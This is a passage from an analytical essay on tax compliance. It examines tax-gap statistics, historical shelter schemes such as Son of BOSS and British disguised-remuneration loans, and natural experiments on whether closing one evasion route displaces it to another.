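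Total receipts are a poor measure of compliance, because revenue can grow with the economy for some time while compliance gets worse. The IRS collected a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* (Cohn, 2026). That was 13.2% more than two years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a separate estimate of fraud. *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss at between $116 billion and $304 billion, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. The estimate combines data on detected fraud, likely fraud within the tax gap, and evasion in the shadow economy, meaning activity that people deliberately hide from the government. This was the GAO's first such estimate (Reilly, 2026, *Tax fraud may cost us more than $300B annually,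 GAO finds*), so it cannot show a trend. It measures evasion, which involves deliberate lying, and leaves out people who get around the rules while telling the truth.

### Legal avoidance and total revenue

Avoidance makes up little of Britain's official tax gap. HMRC's *Background quality report* (2025) defines the tax due as what people would pay if they followed both the letter of the law and Parliament's intention as HMRC interprets it, so in principle the gap includes avoidance. HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025) estimated the avoidance gap for 2023–24 at £0.7 billion, including losses to marketed schemes. That was 1% of the gap and less than 0.1% of the tax due. Another 12% of the gap came from "legal interpretation", where HMRC and a taxpayer disagree about what the law requires. Even if all of that were gaming, it and avoidance together would total about £6 billion.

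But HMRC's avoidance category leaves out tax planning and multinational profit shifting, as TaxWatch points out. The American gap also omits legal avoidance, because avoidance reduces the tax legally owed. Suppose a company owes £100 million, finds a lawful arrangement that cuts its bill to £20 million, and pays in full. The treasury has lost £80 million, but the tax gap is the same in pounds. As a percentage of all tax due, the gap rises very slightly, because the total due has fallen. The low figure for avoidance is therefore good news about arrangements that HMRC can challenge, but it does not measure how much people save through arrangements that HMRC has to accept.

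Total revenue should reflect some of the lawful avoidance that the tax gap leaves out, because such avoidance also reduces what the government collects. The table gives rounded figures using the revenue measure of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This measure includes local taxes and social security contributions.

| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 1965 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
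| United States | about 24% | about 28% | about 25% |
| Britain | about 30% | about 33% | about 35% |
| France | about 34% | about 43% | about 44% |

None of the three countries collected a smaller share in tax in 2023 than in 1965, although money and companies had become much more mobile. The American share fell after 2000, but that year came at the end of a stock market boom, and Congress later cut tax rates. If avoidance had been steadily weakening these tax systems as a whole, the effect should have been visible in revenue after six decades.

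This inference has a serious problem, because governments can replace revenue lost to avoidance by raising taxes on people who cannot avoid them. If a country collects 80 from wages and 20 from profits, and companies learn to avoid half of their tax, the government can make up the loss by raising taxes on wages by an eighth. It still collects 100, so its revenue looks healthy even though employees pay 10 more and companies pay 10 less.

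Wages are an obvious source of replacement revenue. Americans report 99% of wage income accurately, because employers report it to the IRS and withhold the tax. They misreport about 55% of income for which the IRS has little or no outside information, according to Johnson. US federal taxes have also shifted towards wages. In the early 1950s, the corporate income tax raised nearly 6% of GDP and payroll taxes for social insurance raised less than 2%. In recent years, the corporate tax has mostly raised less than 2% and payroll taxes about 6%.

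That shift doesn't prove that employees paid for corporate avoidance. Congress raised payroll taxes to fund growing pension and health programmes, and it cut the main corporate tax rate from 52% to 21%. Many businesses also moved into legal forms whose owners pay individual income tax. But total revenue would have been just as steady if avoidance had caused the entire shift. Steady revenue is therefore evidence that the state can still raise money, which bears on whether damage is recoverable, but much weaker evidence that the losses are small.

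### States that did not survive

Arguing from countries that still have working tax systems also involves a selection problem. Suppose that 100 states start out together and gaming destroys the finances of 40 of them over two centuries. A historian who studies the 60 survivors will find 60 systems that coped. If gaming had destroyed none, the historian would find 100 systems that coped. Each survivor's record could look the same in both cases, so the evidence that matters is how many states are missing and why. (Counting them is not enough, because many states disappeared through conquest or civil war that had little to do with taxes.)

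Relying on tax-gap statistics narrows the sample further, because an authority needs money, skilled auditors and decent records to estimate its own losses. It needs the same things to collect tax. HMRC says that no other revenue authority publishes as comprehensive an estimate every year as it does. The American delay shows that a country can drop out of the evidence just when its record might be getting worse.

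France before 1789 is a natural case to examine because its revenue system failed. In 1788 the Crown expected to take in about 500 million livres and spend about 630 million, roughly half of it on debt. It suspended some payments that August. The king had agreed to summon the Estates-General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and its meeting in May 1789 began the Revolution.

Tax privileges were widespread in this system. In most of the country, nobles and clergy did not pay the *taille*, the main direct tax. A rich commoner could gain this exemption by buying an office that conferred nobility, and the Crown sold such offices because it needed cash. Nobles owed the *vingtième*, a tax on income, but many underreported their income and officials often let them. The salt tax made salt many times more expensive in some provinces than in others, and smugglers made a living from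 the difference.

Only part of this was gaming. Salt smuggling and under-declaring income were evasion, while the law allowed nobles not to pay the *taille*. Buying an office to escape tax looks more like avoidance, but the overseer itself was selling the exemption, giving up future revenue for immediate cash.

War debt was a more direct cause of the crisis. France had borrowed more than a billion livres to fight in the American War of Independence, and it paid high interest because lenders remembered its earlier defaults. Britain had more debt relative to its income and taxed its people more heavily, but it could borrow at lower rates because Parliament regularly voted the taxes to pay its lenders. France could probably have supported its debt if the Crown had been able to tax the economy more fully.

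The French Crown tried and failed to introduce a land tax without exemptions. In 1787 the finance minister, Calonne, proposed one to an assembly made up mostly of nobles and senior clergy, who would not approve it. The *parlements*, law courts that had to register royal edicts, resisted his successor's revised version. Their judges had a personal interest in the outcome because their offices carried noble privileges. But many opponents accepted more equal taxation in principle and also objected because they did not trust the Crown with new permanent taxes that no representative body had approved.

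Exemptions made the Crown poorer and more dependent on loans, but the French system seems to have fallen because the Crown could not get reforms passed, rather than because of gaming itself. People who benefited from the old rules had a large say over whether anyone could change them. Even if a tax-gap series existed for the 1780s, it would miss most of this, because the exemptions were legal.

France could recover from the damage, but the monarchy could not. The revolutionaries voted to end tax privileges in August 1789. After years of collapsing revenue and severe inflation, a later government wrote off two-thirds of the public debt in 1797.

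## Case histories of tax schemes: how long they ran and what they cost

A scheme can run for fifteen years even when the tax gap is only a few per cent. To test whether schemes have a bounded lifetime, we need to know when people began selling each one, when officials first warned against it in public, and when a law, ruling or settlement took the saving away from most of its users. That last date is the scheme's effective closure. The dates are reasonably clear for two American schemes and one British one, though all of them involve some judgement.

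### Paper losses for American professionals

During the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors, dentists and executives bought shares in partnerships that owned apartment buildings, oil wells, cattle or films. The partnerships reported losses, which the investors deducted from their unrelated salaries and fees.

Suppose a dentist in the 50% tax bracket puts $10,000 into such a partnership under the tax rules of 1982. The partnership adds $90,000 of borrowed money and buys a $100,000 share of an apartment building. Rents of $9,000 a year cover the interest on the loan. But the law also lets owners deduct the cost of a building over 15 years, or about $7,000 a year, even if the building keeps its value. The dentist reports a $7,000 loss and saves $3,500 in tax every year, and after three years has recovered more than the original $10,000.

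If the partnership sells the building for $100,000 after ten years, the dentist owes tax on the $70,000 deducted so far, but only at the 20% capital gains rate, which comes to $14,000. The deductions have already saved the dentist $35,000. If the building is a bad investment, the lender can take it but can't pursue the dentist for the rest of the debt.

In 1973 the Treasury asked Congress to stop investors from setting artificial losses against their other income, but Congress did not pass the proposal. In 1976 Congress limited the deductions in some kinds of tax shelter to the money an investor stood to lose, but it exempted real estate. In 1981 it cut the write-off period for buildings to 15 years, which made real estate shelters more valuable. It added penalties for promoters in 1982 and a register of shelters in 1984. By then the IRS was examining hundreds of thousands of shelter returns.

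The passive-loss rules of 1986, which finally worked, were much blunter. Under them, people who take no real part in running a business can deduct its losses only from income of the same passive kind. They can deduct any remaining losses when they have more such income or sell their investment. The dentist's $7,000 loss no longer reduces the tax on fees from patients, and the IRS doesn't have to show that the partnership was a sham. Congress applied the rules to partnerships that people had already joined, phasing them in between 1987 and 1991. The same law cut the top tax rate from 50% to 28%, so the passive-loss rules don't fully explain the collapse in sales that followed.

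Promoters tried to get round the rules by selling "passive income generators", investments designed to produce passive income that people could set against their stranded losses. This business was much smaller than the one it replaced.

Nobody has a reliable total for the tax lost, partly because much of the sheltering was lawful use of deductions that Congress had written. A Treasury study of returns for 1983 gives some idea of the scale. Of the roughly 260,000 returns with more than $250,000 of income before losses, 11% showed tax of no more than 5% of that income. Investors had also put up buildings that made sense only with the tax saving. Many economists think that closing the shelters abruptly pushed down commercial property prices and deepened the losses of the savings banks that had lent against those buildings.

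### Son of BOSS and KPMG

By the late 1990s, American accounting firms, law firms and banks were selling another kind of loss that did not depend on owning a business. The best-known scheme was Son of BOSS, named after an earlier shelter called the "bond and option sales strategy". Suppose an entrepreneur sells a company at a $20 million gain and owes 20% of it, or $4 million, in tax.

1. The entrepreneur buys an option from a bank for $20 million and sells the bank a nearly identical option for $19.8 million. The pair costs $200,000.
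2. The entrepreneur puts both options into a partnership. The promoter's lawyers argue that the first option counts as a $20 million contribution, but that the obligation under the second doesn't count, because it might never fall due.
3. The entrepreneur leaves the partnership, taking assets worth $200,000, and sells them. On paper, an investment of $20 million has shrunk to $200,000, which is a loss of $19.8 million.
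4. This loss cancels all but $200,000 of the gain, and the tax falls from $4 million to $40,000.

The IRS warned taxpayers against BOSS in December 1999 and against Son of BOSS in August 2000. Sales then dwindled, but the IRS still had to find the buyers, and some promoters fought in court to keep their client lists secret. In 2003 the Treasury issued regulations that counted the second option and made them retroactive to October 1999. Some courts later refused to apply them to deals made before they were issued.

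In 2004 the IRS offered a settlement in which buyers gave up the whole loss they had claimed and usually paid a penalty of 10% or 20%. By March 2005 the IRS had collected $3.2 billion. Estimates at the time put the lost tax at about $6 billion, so the IRS seems to have recovered roughly half, although the $3.2 billion includes interest and penalties.

Some buyers escaped because the IRS was slow. The owners of Home Concrete & Supply used a version of the shelter on their 1999 returns. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax, but it did not act until 2006. It argued that a six-year limit applied, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in 2012. In 2015, Congress lengthened the time limit for such cases.

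From 1996, the accounting firm KPMG sold several related shelters that a 1984 law required it to register with the IRS. In 1998 one of its partners calculated that the average unregistered deal would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000, and recommended against registering. KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax, and paid $456 million to avoid prosecution, several times what it had earned from the shelters. If its partners had expected such a payment in 1998, the calculation would have favored registering.

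Large companies also used tax shelters. American banks, for example, deducted the cost of "leasing" trams and sewers from European cities, which immediately leased them back. In 2003 the GAO told Congress that an IRS contractor had estimated the cost of abusive shelters at about $12 billion to $15 billion a year from 1993 to 1999, close to 1% of federal revenue.

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a deal must now both change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the deal, and reliance on a lawyer's opinion is no defence. Removing that defence was probably the most useful change, since buyers of Son of BOSS had paid for opinion letters largely to protect themselves from penalties. But the statute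 came six years after the main settlement and covered only later deals.

Promoters went on selling shelters to the same sort of customer. In a syndicated conservation easement, investors bought land through a partnership, gave up the right to build on it and deducted the inflated appraised value of that right as a charitable gift. The IRS issued a warning in December 2016, and Congress capped the deductions six years later.

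### British loans that nobody repaid

The loan schemes that Neidle described disguised wages as loans. Suppose a client pays £60,000 for a contractor's work in the early 2010s. On an ordinary payroll, about £22,000 goes to income tax and National Insurance, and the contractor takes home about £38,000. In the scheme, the contractor works through an umbrella company, which employs temporary workers and handles their pay. The scheme's promoter keeps £12,000 as a fee. The umbrella company pays the contractor a salary of £10,000, which is too little to attract much tax, and sends the other £38,000 to an offshore trust, which lends it to the contractor. The contractor receives £48,000 in total, and nobody expects the loan to be repaid.

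The promoter took a fee equal to more than half of the missing tax. A fee of that size was normal, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025). Ray McCann, a former president of the Chartered Institute of Taxation who led the review, found that promoters typically charged 18% to 20% of the contract's value. He thought some workers could have believed that part of the fee was going to HMRC as tax.

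According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee, *Disguised Remuneration Tax Avoidance Schemes and the Loan Charge* (Harra, 2024), HMRC opened its first enquiries into these schemes before 1999 and began fighting them in court in 2002. In 2004 a minister warned that the government would change the law retrospectively if it had to. HMRC lost some early cases, so someone buying a scheme in 2008 could point to rulings in the taxpayer's favour. The Supreme Court later rejected or declined to follow those rulings.

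Parliament's targeted law took effect in December 2010. Large employers mostly stopped using the schemes and settled their old bills, as Harra reports, but promoters redesigned the schemes for everyone else. Some new versions hid the loan, and others treated the worker as self-employed so that there was no employer. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Rangers, a Scottish football club that had paid players and staff through trusts between 2001 and 2009. The court held that the money was taxable as earnings when the club paid it into the trust. Promoters' customers then largely stopped arguing that the money was tax-free and argued instead that HMRC had used the wrong procedure to collect the tax.

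By then tens of thousands of people had unresolved bills, and in 2016 the government announced the loan charge to deal with all of them at once. Anyone who still owed money under such a scheme on 5 April 2019 would pay tax on the whole balance as though they had earned it that year, even if the loans went back to April 1999. Taxing many years of loans in a single year pushed some people into higher tax brackets than they had ever been in. The charge also covered years for which HMRC had never opened an enquiry.

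The government expected the charge and related measures to raise £3.2 billion in five years, but has since scaled the charge back. After a review in 2019 it dropped loans made before December 2010. That and other changes cost an estimated £620 million. McCann's review in 2025 concluded that the remaining users mistrusted HMRC too much to settle on the existing terms. The government responded by taxing the loans in the years when people received them, cancelling late-payment interest and writing off the first £5,000 of each bill, with the total reduction capped at £70,000. In HM Treasury's example, someone who earned £30,000 a year, used a scheme for three years and owes £21,422, which is close to the median, has their bill cut by 89%. About 30% of the individuals could owe nothing, and the concessions should cost about £365 million by 2030–31.

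HMRC opened the new loan charge settlement in September 2026, as 4ni's *HMRC Launches Loan Charge Settlement Scheme Offering Major Bill Reductions* (2026) reported. HMRC plans to contact everyone eligible by spring 2028, 29 years after the earliest loans that the charge originally covered. About 27,000 individuals and employers had not resolved their cases when the government announced the terms, and another 11,000 had not finished paying.

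McCann concluded that HMRC should have challenged the schemes much sooner, and that the long wait for the Rangers ruling allowed promoters to go on selling them. In a draft of his report, he argued that a scheme "works" until a judge decides otherwise. HMRC objected that a court applies the law as it stood at the time, so the scheme had never worked. McCann changed the sentence to say that a scheme appears to most people to work until then. HMRC is right about the law, but McCann's version better explains the buyers' behaviour, since they had to decide before there was a final ruling.

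### The lags

| | American partnership losses | Son of BOSS and the KPMG shelters | British loan schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About 1970 | About 1996 | By 1999 |
| First official warning | 1973 | 2000 | 2004 |
| Effective closure | 1986 | 2004 | 2010 for large employers; 2017 for the legal argument |
| Start to warning | 3 years | 4 years | At least 5 years |
| Warning to closure | 13 years | 4 years | 6 or 13 years |
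| Start to closure | 16 years | 8 years | At least 11 or 18 years |
| Estimated tax lost | No reliable total | About $6 billion for Son of BOSS; at least $2.5 billion for KPMG's shelters, with some overlap | No reliable total |
| Amount recovered | Unknown | $3.2 billion by March 2005, plus $456 million from KPMG | £4.2 billion in agreed settlements by March 2024, not all of it necessarily paid |
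| Successor | Passive income generators, then the loss shelters of the 1990s | Syndicated conservation easements | Pay described as grants, advances or annuities |

In two of the three cases, most of the delay came after the first warning. The Treasury understood the American partnerships within about three years, then waited 13 more for a law that worked. British ministers threatened retrospective legislation in 2004, and the Supreme Court settled the main point 13 years later. Faster detection would have saved only a few years in either case, because the slow parts were legislation, litigation and finding the customers. Germany also took about a decade after its banking association's warning to close the cum-ex trades, in which several people reclaimed a dividend tax that only one of them had paid.

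Long-running schemes cost less than they appear to because governments can collect some of the tax retroactively, but such collection is unreliable. American courts set limits on it, and the British government found it politically hard to collect old bills from contractors on modest incomes. Harra says that employers accounted for about 80% of the £3.9 billion in settlements HMRC had reached by March 2023, and that HMRC can't quantify what the remaining users owe because its records of their loans are incomplete.

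These schemes are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose officials close nine of ten schemes after one year and the other after 15. The average lifetime is 2.4 years, but the long scheme accounts for 15 of the schemes' 24 combined years, so a journalist who investigates whatever is on sale will find it more often than all the others together. It will also have the most victims and the largest court case. Schemes that officials stopped early are mostly missing from the histories. In Britain, early action is possible partly because promoters have had to disclose certain schemes to HMRC since 2004, so that ministers can change the law before many people have bought them.

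A table of closures also leaves out schemes that nobody ever found, since they have no closing date, and this omission biases the sample the other way. The three cases therefore show that a scheme can survive for more than a decade after officials have condemned it, but not how often that happens.

### What became of the British market

Tax losses from schemes that promoters sell to individuals have fallen substantially. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) puts them at £1.5 billion in 2005–06 and about £0.5 billion in its latest estimate at the time. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022) puts the loss at about £0.4 billion in 2020–21. As a share of all tax due, losses fell from about 0.34% to 0.06%. In June 2025 HMRC estimated £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but it had changed its method, so the drop from £0.4 billion may not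 be real.

The number of individuals using schemes has not fallen in the same way. HMRC counted 31,000 in 2020–21 and about 36,000 in 2022–23. These counts tend to grow as HMRC closes cases and discovers that people used schemes in earlier years. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reported HMRC's first figure for 2018–19 as 30,000, and two years later HMRC had raised it to 40,000. The number of employers using schemes has fallen more clearly, from about 5,000 in 2016–17 to 1,000 in 2020–21.

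Nearly all the schemes still on sale derive from the loan scheme. Such schemes made up about 99% of the market in 2020–21, although promoters now often call the untaxed money a grant, a salary advance or an annuity rather than a loan. Large banks and professional firms used to sell avoidance to the rich, but Harra says they have largely left the market. Today's promoters seldom belong to a professional body and sell in bulk to lower-paid workers. Hospital work was the most common sector among users on a payroll in 2020–21, at 17%, though HMRC records only each person's best-paid job, which may not be the one involving the scheme.

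This pattern fits Fleischer's account of what restrains avoidance. Firms with reputations and licences to lose gave up the business, and people without either took it over.

HMRC said in 2022 that between 20 and 30 organisations sold most of the schemes, and it gave the same range in 2025, after three years of new powers and penalties. Each organisation typically controls several umbrella companies, and HMRC estimated that 70 to 80 such companies were running schemes in 2022. Many closed within two or three years, after which a new company opened with a new scheme. The business of selling untaxed pay has nonetheless lasted more than 25 years. In an older example, a firm called Hyrax sold a Jersey trust scheme that HMRC's *Tax avoidance promoter fined £1 million* identifies as the successor to K2, which made headlines in the early 2010s.

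HMRC has become faster at closing schemes. HM Treasury says HMRC now closes them within months by publishing their names and issuing stop notices, which make it a crime to keep selling them. HMRC also tries to write to new users within two months of spotting them. It named about 71 schemes in 2024, bringing the total from 64 to 135, and another 69 in 2025–26, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). This steady rate of about 70 a year suggests that promoters are still launching new schemes about as fast as HMRC can name them, and that losses have stayed low because each scheme now has less time to run.

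The number of stop notices fell from 40 to 8 in the same year. HMRC says it stopped many schemes earlier by other means, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. In *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024), TaxWatch complained that HMRC had delayed its figures on the market, found no sign of criminal prosecutions of promoters in the previous five years, and doubted that HMRC would ever collect a £1 million penalty it had imposed on one promoter. HMRC says that courts have convicted more than 20 people, most of them promoters, since 2016 over arrangements sold as avoidance. According to Harra, none of the convictions was for promoting or operating a scheme covered by the loan charge, because mass-marketing avoidance was not in itself an offence.

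Two newer measures target the business model. Since April 2026, the recruitment agency that supplies a worker, or the client if there is no agency, has been liable for any payroll tax that an umbrella company fails to pay. This gives agencies a strong reason to avoid suspicious umbrella companies. The Finance Act 2026 also strengthened the sanctions on promoters, after the government proposed banning the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of working. It is too early to tell whether either measure has reduced the number of schemes launched.

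### The American revival

In Bloomberg's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS from 2023 to 2025, describes a booming US market for abusive tax shelters. Drawing on a Bloomberg Tax investigation, he reports that promoters are advertising through wealth advisers, social media and conferences. He links the boom to staff losses at the IRS and the further budget cuts it expects.

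One scheme promised a $250,000 charitable deduction for a $50,000 investment. Shell companies would buy digital technology and supposedly donate it to charity at a valuation of five times its cost. For someone taxed at 35%, the deduction would save $87,500, for a profit of $37,500 if the IRS accepted the valuation. Like the conservation easements, the scheme relied on overvaluing a gift. Another scheme sells nonexistent tax credits that supposedly come from Native American tribes, and some buyers have taken out loans to pay for them.

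Werfel had seen something similar with the employee retention credit, a pandemic subsidy for businesses that kept their staff. Promoters kept selling help with claims long after the period the credit covered had ended. The IRS used new funding from Congress to stop billions of dollars in fraudulent claims, but it had already paid many others. It recovered some of those payments from the businesses, but by then most of the promoters had disappeared.

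This is weaker evidence than the British figures, because Werfel gives no count of shelters or estimate of the tax lost, and as a former commissioner he has an obvious reason to favour a larger IRS. Promoters may also have become more visible without selling more shelters. Still, the timing is what one would expect if the earlier closures had depended on people believing the IRS would catch them. The economic substance law of 2010 remains in force with its penalties undiminished, but they deter only buyers who expect an audit.

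Werfel warns those buyers that the IRS normally has three years to audit a return, and longer in cases of fraud, so in spring 2029 it could still challenge a shelter claimed in spring 2026. He expects AI to help by flagging suspicious returns. Staff will still have to examine those returns and assess the tax before the deadline. The IRS missed that deadline with Home Concrete's owners, even though it had publicly condemned Son of BOSS within months of receiving their returns.

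## Natural experiments: whether closing one route reduces gaming or moves it

The histories of the City bonuses and the British loan schemes don't show how much gaming the closures ended and how much they displaced. Economists can measure displacement more directly by comparing people affected by a new check with similar people who aren't, or the same people just before and after it. Most of the good studies concern evasion, because researchers can check a tax return against bank records but can't check a clever legal argument in a similar way. Evaders also risk prosecution, so they may give up more easily than avoiders.

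### Income that somebody else reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The auditors found almost no under-reporting of income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported to the agency. People left out roughly 40% of the income that no third party had reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so evasion came to about 2% of the total. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared, since they were already declaring almost all of it.

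This suggests that displacement is limited, because an employee whose employer reports all their income has no other income to hide. Even if Danes had hidden all the income that nobody else reported, they would have hidden only about 5% of their total income.

But the experiment didn't change which income third parties reported, so it can't show how people react when a new reporting requirement closes a route they already use. Auditors also can't find income that leaves no trace in Denmark, such as interest on a secret Swiss account.

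### Ecuadorian firms that found new costs

Ecuador provided a test of new reporting in 2011 and 2012, when its tax authority compared the sales that firms had declared on old returns with records from their customers, credit card companies and customs. It then emailed almost 8,000 firms that had declared too little, asking them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the returns before and after the emails. Firms that received no email almost never amended an old return, so the emails very probably caused the changes.

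Firms pay tax on profit, which is sales minus costs. In the two later rounds, where the email quoted the authority's figure, firms that raised their declared sales did so by 93 cents for every missing dollar. Across all three rounds, firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added sales. Suppose the authority finds $100,000 of missing sales:

1. The firm adds $93,000 to its declared sales.
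2. It adds about $89,300 to its declared costs.
3. Its taxable profit therefore rises by only about $3,700.
4. Firms must give 15% of their profits to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the extra tax is about $790. It would have been $21,250 if the firm had accepted the whole correction and left its costs alone.

If all the added costs were false, displacement was 96%. In the earlier model, where each closed scheme returns with probability d, that rate would make steady losses 25 times as large as they would be without displacement. (This assumes that every later check meets the same response, whereas Ecuador's authority was planning audits to follow up.)

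Some of the costs may have been genuine. Ecuadorian auditors look for firms with suspiciously low profit margins, so a firm that leaves out sales has a reason to leave out costs too, to keep its margin looking normal. Such a firm would have been hiding its size more than its profit, and the 96% would exaggerate how much evasion moved. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest correction explains most of the pattern. More than a quarter of the firms had originally declared no sales, and they tended to add costs that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

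In the first round, the authority emailed firms that their sales figure was too low but did not say by how much. Firms that raised their declared sales then admitted only 36 cents of each missing dollar. They seem to have guessed how much the authority knew and admitted no more than that.

The authority lost roughly eight times as much tax to firms that ignored its email as to firms that accepted its figure but reported offsetting costs. If every firm in the two later rounds had accepted the figure and left its costs unchanged, tax would have risen by $193 million. Firms that amended their returns accounted for only about $23 million of this, and firms that ignored the email accounted for the other $170 million. All three rounds together raised about $2 million. Firms could ignore the email with little risk, because the law allowed prosecution only if the notice had been delivered by hand,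 and the authority couldn't afford to do that for thousands of firms.

Carrillo and colleagues also cite Dean Yang's 2008 study of Philippine customs, which found that importers shifted towards another way of avoiding import duty when enforcement tightened against the first. Neither result is surprising, since in both countries the authorities closed one route and left a cheap substitute open.

### Deposits that moved to another haven

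Rich countries made a similar mistake with tax havens on a larger scale. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens. These counted towards the quota but didn't help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

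Under the treaties, countries also shared information only on request. French officials could ask Switzerland about a particular person they already had good reason to suspect, but they couldn't ask for a list of French account holders. The United States made only 894 requests under its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, even though a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

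In *The End of Bank Secrecy*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) used confidential Bank for International Settlements data on how much residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. If evaders owned half the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders withdrew about 22% of their money.

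Most of it seems to have gone to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. In a secretly recorded conversation, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving the client's $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

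The estimates can also be used to roughly calculate displacement, the share of deposits leaving one haven that moves to others. Suppose French residents have €100 million in havens, including €10 million in one that signs a treaty with France. In Johannesen and Zucman's estimates that weight treaties by the deposits they cover, the treaty reduces French deposits in that haven by about 14%, or €1.4 million, and raises them in the other havens by about 1.2%, or €1.1 million. Displacement is therefore about 80%, but the margin of error on the €1.1 million is wide enough to include both no displacement and complete displacement.

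The evidence for shifting has other weaknesses. When the study allowed for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven, it still detected the treaties' effect on deposits but not the movement to other havens. Stable deposits also don't prove that evasion continued, because owners could have left their money in place and started declaring it. The study found no sign of this among Swiss accounts but couldn't rule it out elsewhere.

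### What changed when reporting became automatic

In 2013 the G20 endorsed a much broader system, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks and other financial institutions must identify the foreign owners of their accounts and report the balances and income every year. Governments then send these reports to the owners' home countries without waiting for a request. Exchanges began in 2017 and 2018. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including the main offshore centres that had taken in money after 2009. The United States runs its own system, which requires foreign banks to report on American clients.

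Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched the reports Denmark received, about 650,000 a year, to the tax, wealth and bank transfer records of the whole Danish population. They compared transfers home from people's own foreign accounts with other payments from abroad, before and after the reform. They also tracked how many people declared foreign income, and ran a random audit experiment on people whose tax returns didn't match the banks' reports.

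Of every 100 kroner that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad, they estimate that:

- owners brought about 40 back to Denmark;
- owners left about 20 abroad but started declaring them;
- about 10 remained undeclared, but the tax agency could now find them through audits;
- about 30 remained out of sight.

The paper reports this as a 70% fall in the offshore tax gap. That figure includes the 10 kroner the agency could collect with enough audits, so the fall that came from owners changing their own behaviour is nearer 60%. Even so, the result is very different from what happened after 2009. If all of the last 30 kroner had moved to a new hiding place, displacement would be 30%. It is probably lower, because some of that money may have stayed in banks that failed to report it. For Danes who had transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts, the paper found that Denmark had received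 no report in nearly 30% of cases.

Evaders could have moved into assets that the standard doesn't cover, such as property. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this possibility by following money as it leaves Norway, whatever the owner later buys with it. Between 2006 and 2012, a household that moved from just below the richest 1% into the richest 0.1% became about ten times as likely to make a large transfer to a haven. After 2013 the effect was much weaker. When a household sent a large sum to a haven, its tax payments fell by about 7% in the earlier period and by less than 1% in the later one, a fall that could not be distinguished from zero.

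This is encouraging because it concerns people who are becoming rich, not only those with old secret accounts. If every new fortune were still hidden, repatriating the old ones would help only temporarily. However, the Norwegian study has no comparison group of taxpayers unaffected by the reform, so other changes after 2013 could explain part of the fall. Its measure would presumably also miss someone who bought a London flat by paying a British bank directly. Newly rich Norwegians also became more likely to set up holding companies after 2013, although they did not use them to send more money to havens, so some may have replaced illegal evasion with legal avoidance.

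The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide fell by a factor of about three in ten years. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that total offshore wealth, net of debts, stayed at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. Evasion can fall while offshore wealth holds steady because owning a foreign account is legal. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), owners failed to report more than 90% of offshore wealth before the reforms. If evasion then fell by two-thirds, hidden offshore wealth went from a little over 6% of household financial wealth to about 2%. Oxfam, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich and has little reason to exaggerate the improvement, also accepts that the untaxed share has fallen substantially.

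The worldwide figure is less certain than the Danish one. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries may benefit less because they have less capacity to process the reports. Boas and colleagues partly answer this concern by citing newer studies of France, South Africa and Colombia, which all found large improvements in compliance.

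The reports still have large gaps. Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, says that havens report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold. Shell companies can obscure who owns an account. Some people own the investment firms that are supposed to report their wealth, and some countries don't take part. Before the standard took effect, some taxpayers moved money from financial assets into property. Governments agreed in November 2024 to pursue worldwide reporting of crypto-assets, according to the OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2024*, but the system still doesn't cover property.

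### Multinational profits and the minimum tax

Multinational companies can avoid tax without hiding anything. Suppose a French subsidiary earns €100 million and pays €80 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use a brand. France then taxes only the remaining €20 million. The payment appears in the accounts, where French officials can see it and challenge the amount.

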